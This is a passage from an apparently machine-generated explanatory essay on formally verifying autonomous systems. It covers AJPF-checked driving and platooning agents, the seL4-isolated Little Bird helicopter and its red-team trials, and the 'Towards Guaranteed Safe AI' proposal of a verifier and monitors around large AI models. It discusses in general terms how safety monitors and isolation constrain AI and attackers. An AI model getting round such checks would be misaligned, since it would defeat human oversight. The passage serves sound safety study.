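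Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that leaves this calculation to another component and receives the result as a yes-or-no percept, "safe". Three other percepts report whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. Unlike the controller in the original proof, the agent has a goal, to drive at the speed limit. The researchers used AJPF to verify that this goal never leads the agent to accelerate unless it believes the distance is safe. A second version follows the British Highway Code by keeping to the left lane and overtaking on the right. They proved that this version changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe.

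There is a gap between the two proofs, because the rule requires a car to brake when it is too close, while the property Dennis and colleagues checked only restricts when the car may accelerate. A car that kept a steady speed while too close would satisfy the property and break the rule. The agent's program does include a plan for braking when the distance stops being safe, but showing that it always brakes when the rule requires it would take a further check.

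The agent's proof also assumes that the other component calculates "safe" correctly. If a programmer forgot to include the reaction time, the required gap in the example would shrink from 88 metres to 45. The agent would still pass the same check but would follow the car in front much too closely.

### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at short distances. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that decide when a vehicle may join or leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, who tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the joining driver changes lane manually. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer, automatic steering takes over at less than 20 metres, and the gap closes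 to about 5 metres.

AJPF could not check the whole platoon, because the combinations of beliefs and messages were too numerous, and it has no way to represent deadlines. The researchers therefore divided the work between AJPF and Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks:

| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The actual program of one agent | A hand-made model of a leader and three vehicles |
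| Example requirement | A vehicle never starts to change lane without the leader's agreement | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Time | About 12 hours for some requirements | Less than 3 seconds |

In AJPF, the researchers replaced the other vehicles and the radio link with an over-approximation that has no clocks. In Uppaal, they replaced each agent with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs but no beliefs or intentions. They proved that if every agent passes the AJPF check and the simplified platoon passes the Uppaal check, the whole platoon meets both sets of requirements.

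This theorem has two conditions. First, the automata in Uppaal must behave like the agents' programs. The researchers built the automata by hand, described their behaviour in logical formulas and checked those formulas against the agent code, though they wanted a stronger link that software could generate. Second, each part of a requirement must be about either time or the agent's beliefs and intentions, not both. The theorem covers "the manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes it has started", because one can check the two halves separately, but not "within five seconds, the agent believes the manoeuvre has started". Verifying Fisher's robot, which should believe it has received a request and intend to reply within 30 seconds, therefore requires a different method.

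Even a single agent became too large to verify when Kamali and colleagues included two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and one to dissolve it if the delay was too serious. AJPF could not verify any property of the agent with these procedures, so the team left both out of the verified program. The proof therefore covers normal joining and leaving, but not the decisions the agent would need to make when communication fails.

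*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added a third kind of analysis. It distinguishes a vehicle's "reservation", the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, from its "claim", the space it wants in the lane it hopes to enter. If the vehicle decides that changing lane is safe, the claim becomes a reservation. The researchers still describe AJPF as resource-heavy.

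### The Little Bird helicopter

The robots, cars and platoons all have a verified decision-maker above unverified components. In Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, the verified part is the seL4 kernel, which runs beneath the programs on the mission computer and isolates them from one another.

This work was part of a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2013 a "red team" of professional hackers took over the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages equipment such as the camera. A separate flight computer controls the motors.

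They first moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This did not make it any safer, because an attacker who got in could still reach everything. Next, they split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. The result had very different levels of evidence for different parts:

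| Part of the mission computer | Evidence that it works | What limits the damage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proofs of correctness and isolation | Nothing, since everything else relies on it |
| Communication, encryption and mission manager | A programming language that prevents many kinds of crash, but no proof of correct behaviour | Isolation from the other parts |
| Network software | Careful programming in C | Encryption, which stops it from forging commands |
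| Camera software on Linux | None, and the engineers expected it to have weaknesses | Isolation, and checks by the mission manager on the data it sends |

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The red team had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given it full control of the camera's virtual machine, but the team could not escape the virtual machine or affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The seL4 project's website reports a similar result from 2021, when hackers at the DEF CON convention failed to take over a quadcopter built in the same programme.

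These trials are good evidence that the isolation works in practice, but as Klein and colleagues point out, the trials do not prove the system secure. The argument that isolation makes the whole helicopter secure was informal. CAmkES, the software that connects the components, generates proofs for its communication code, but at the time these covered only one type of connection. The proof that the system starts up correctly applied to a model of the start-up program rather than its code. The seL4 proofs also leave out the processor's caches and the possibility of learning secrets by measuring how long operations take.

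With isolation, the effort of verification barely depends on the size of the isolated software. The engineers could have doubled the camera code without adding to the proof of seL4. But this works only for requirements that the arrangement of components can enforce by itself. seL4 can stop the camera from sending commands to the flight computer, but it cannot ensure that the mission manager chooses a sensible route.

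A verified agent and a verified kernel would therefore complement each other. The proofs about the satellite and cruise-control agents assume that no other program on the computer changes the agent's beliefs, and seL4 can guarantee this. Checking the agent can cover some of the decisions that isolation does not cover.

### Objections to verifying only the decision-maker

A correct decision based on a false belief can still kill someone. *Verifying autonomous systems* argues that it still matters whether an agent knowingly chose something dangerous. If a robot causes harm because its information was poor, engineers can improve the information, but few safeguards would help against a robot that chose the harm deliberately. Verification can rule out that deliberate choice, which is useful to an accident investigator or a certification authority but is only part of what makes a car safe for a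 passenger.

Careful design can deal with some missing information. The cruise-control agent accelerates only if it has the belief that the distance is safe, so it does not accelerate when a broken sensor leaves it without that belief. This does not protect against a sensor that wrongly reports a safe distance, so engineers still need to measure how often that happens.

Leaving out a detailed model of the world also makes the search larger. The cruise-control agent's four percepts give 16 combinations, including four in which the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Excluding those four would leave only 12 to check, but Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor could report both, and the agent's proof would no longer cover that fault. They suggest replacing the random inputs with a simple automaton of the physical system, which would reduce the number of states but bring back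 some of the modelling they had avoided.

Some components are hard to divide any further. Heiser does not expect modularity to make seL4 much less work to verify, because almost everything in it affects everything else. He jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". A rational agent could have the same problem. If engineers move every routine task into other components, the remaining program may be short but still take a lot of work to verify, because it makes the decisions in which many considerations interact.

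seL4's developers could justify the expense because many systems can use the same kernel. They verified general mechanisms, such as separating programs and passing messages, and each new system needs only its own configuration. An agent's plans are usually specific to one application, so its developers have fewer chances to spread the cost. They can reuse the interpreter and perhaps some common plans, but a rescue robot's rules are of little use to a satellite.

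The hardest choices may also be made outside the agent, by the planning components that supply its options. Suppose a planner offers three routes and misses a fourth that is much safer. The agent may correctly choose the best of the three, and its proof will still hold. Giving the agent a smaller role makes it easier to verify, but the proof then guarantees less about the quality of the final decision.

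*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent programmed to drive an autonomous taxi on a simple simulated grid with stationary obstacles. If the agent cannot avoid a crash, it should hit the obstacle that would do the least damage to the vehicle. AJPF confirmed that it chooses an obstacle with a "low" damage rating if there is one, and otherwise a "moderate" one. This choice is easy to check because three obstacles with three possible ratings give only 27 combinations.

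The simulated environment supplies the ratings. In a real car, another component would have to recognise each obstacle and estimate the damage within a fraction of a second, which is much harder than choosing the lowest of three ratings. The requirement would also need to change. A pedestrian would usually do less damage to a car than a wall would, so an agent that met this requirement could choose to hit the pedestrian.

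One reply is that the agent can reject all of the planner's suggestions. If it can check each plan against a few firm rules, a poor planner will make the system less useful but cannot make it break those rules. Fisher told Muehlhauser that some robotics researchers were adding a "monitor" or "governor" that judges whether an action is safe or ethical before the robot takes it, and he regarded this as another kind of high-level agent. The system still needs something safe to do when it rejects every plan, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop as a ground robot often can.

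### A small checker around a large AI model

A similar idea might work for AI systems that are far too large to verify directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes surrounding such a system with three components. A world model describes the effects of the AI's outputs mathematically. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least provide a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

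The AI doesn't have to be interpretable, because the verifier can check its output instead of its internal workings. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier must show that the two programs are equivalent. The difficulty depends on the programs, not on the number of parameters in the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

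Only the proof checker is this small. The world model and the specification also belong to the trusted base, and they could be enormous. Even the small Signal test program needed about 26,000 trusted lines. Checking outputs also requires continuing work, since every new plan needs a new proof. If the proof does not arrive in time, the system needs a fallback. The paper's design for a self-driving car therefore includes a backup system with a smaller specification. It also includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving.

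Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Including the chance of error at each step makes the guarantee more realistic, but it can also make it very weak. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety after 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Guaranteeing 99.9% over the same 1,000 steps would require an error chance of about one in a million per step.

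Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But an accurate model inside an AI helps only if people can examine and trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate.

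Their solution is to model a set of possible human actions and require safety for all of them. AJPF over-approximates an agent's percepts in the same way. The set must include what people really do, but if it is too large, useful actions become impossible to approve. For example, if the model allows an oncoming driver to swerve across the road at any moment, no verifier can prove that it is safe to drive along an ordinary two-way street.

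Their remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The rescue robots support this point. Writing down the assumption that the human stays still makes it obvious when the proof does not apply, but the human may still move.

Writing the specification may be just as difficult. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which closely resembles Fisher's approach. Checking beliefs makes small rational agents easier to verify because a model checker can read their beliefs directly. Nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a large neural network, so the method can't yet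 be used on chatbots built from one.

Narrower applications are more promising. The paper suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In each, as in the helicopter, a small component controls one important action, and people can state what it must prevent without describing everything else the system does.

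Progress since 2024 has mostly helped with the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs, and the xv6 proof shows that it now can. That project started from an existing formal model of the processor, but a household robot, another of the paper's examples, would need a model of homes and of how the people in them behave. No official description of either exists.
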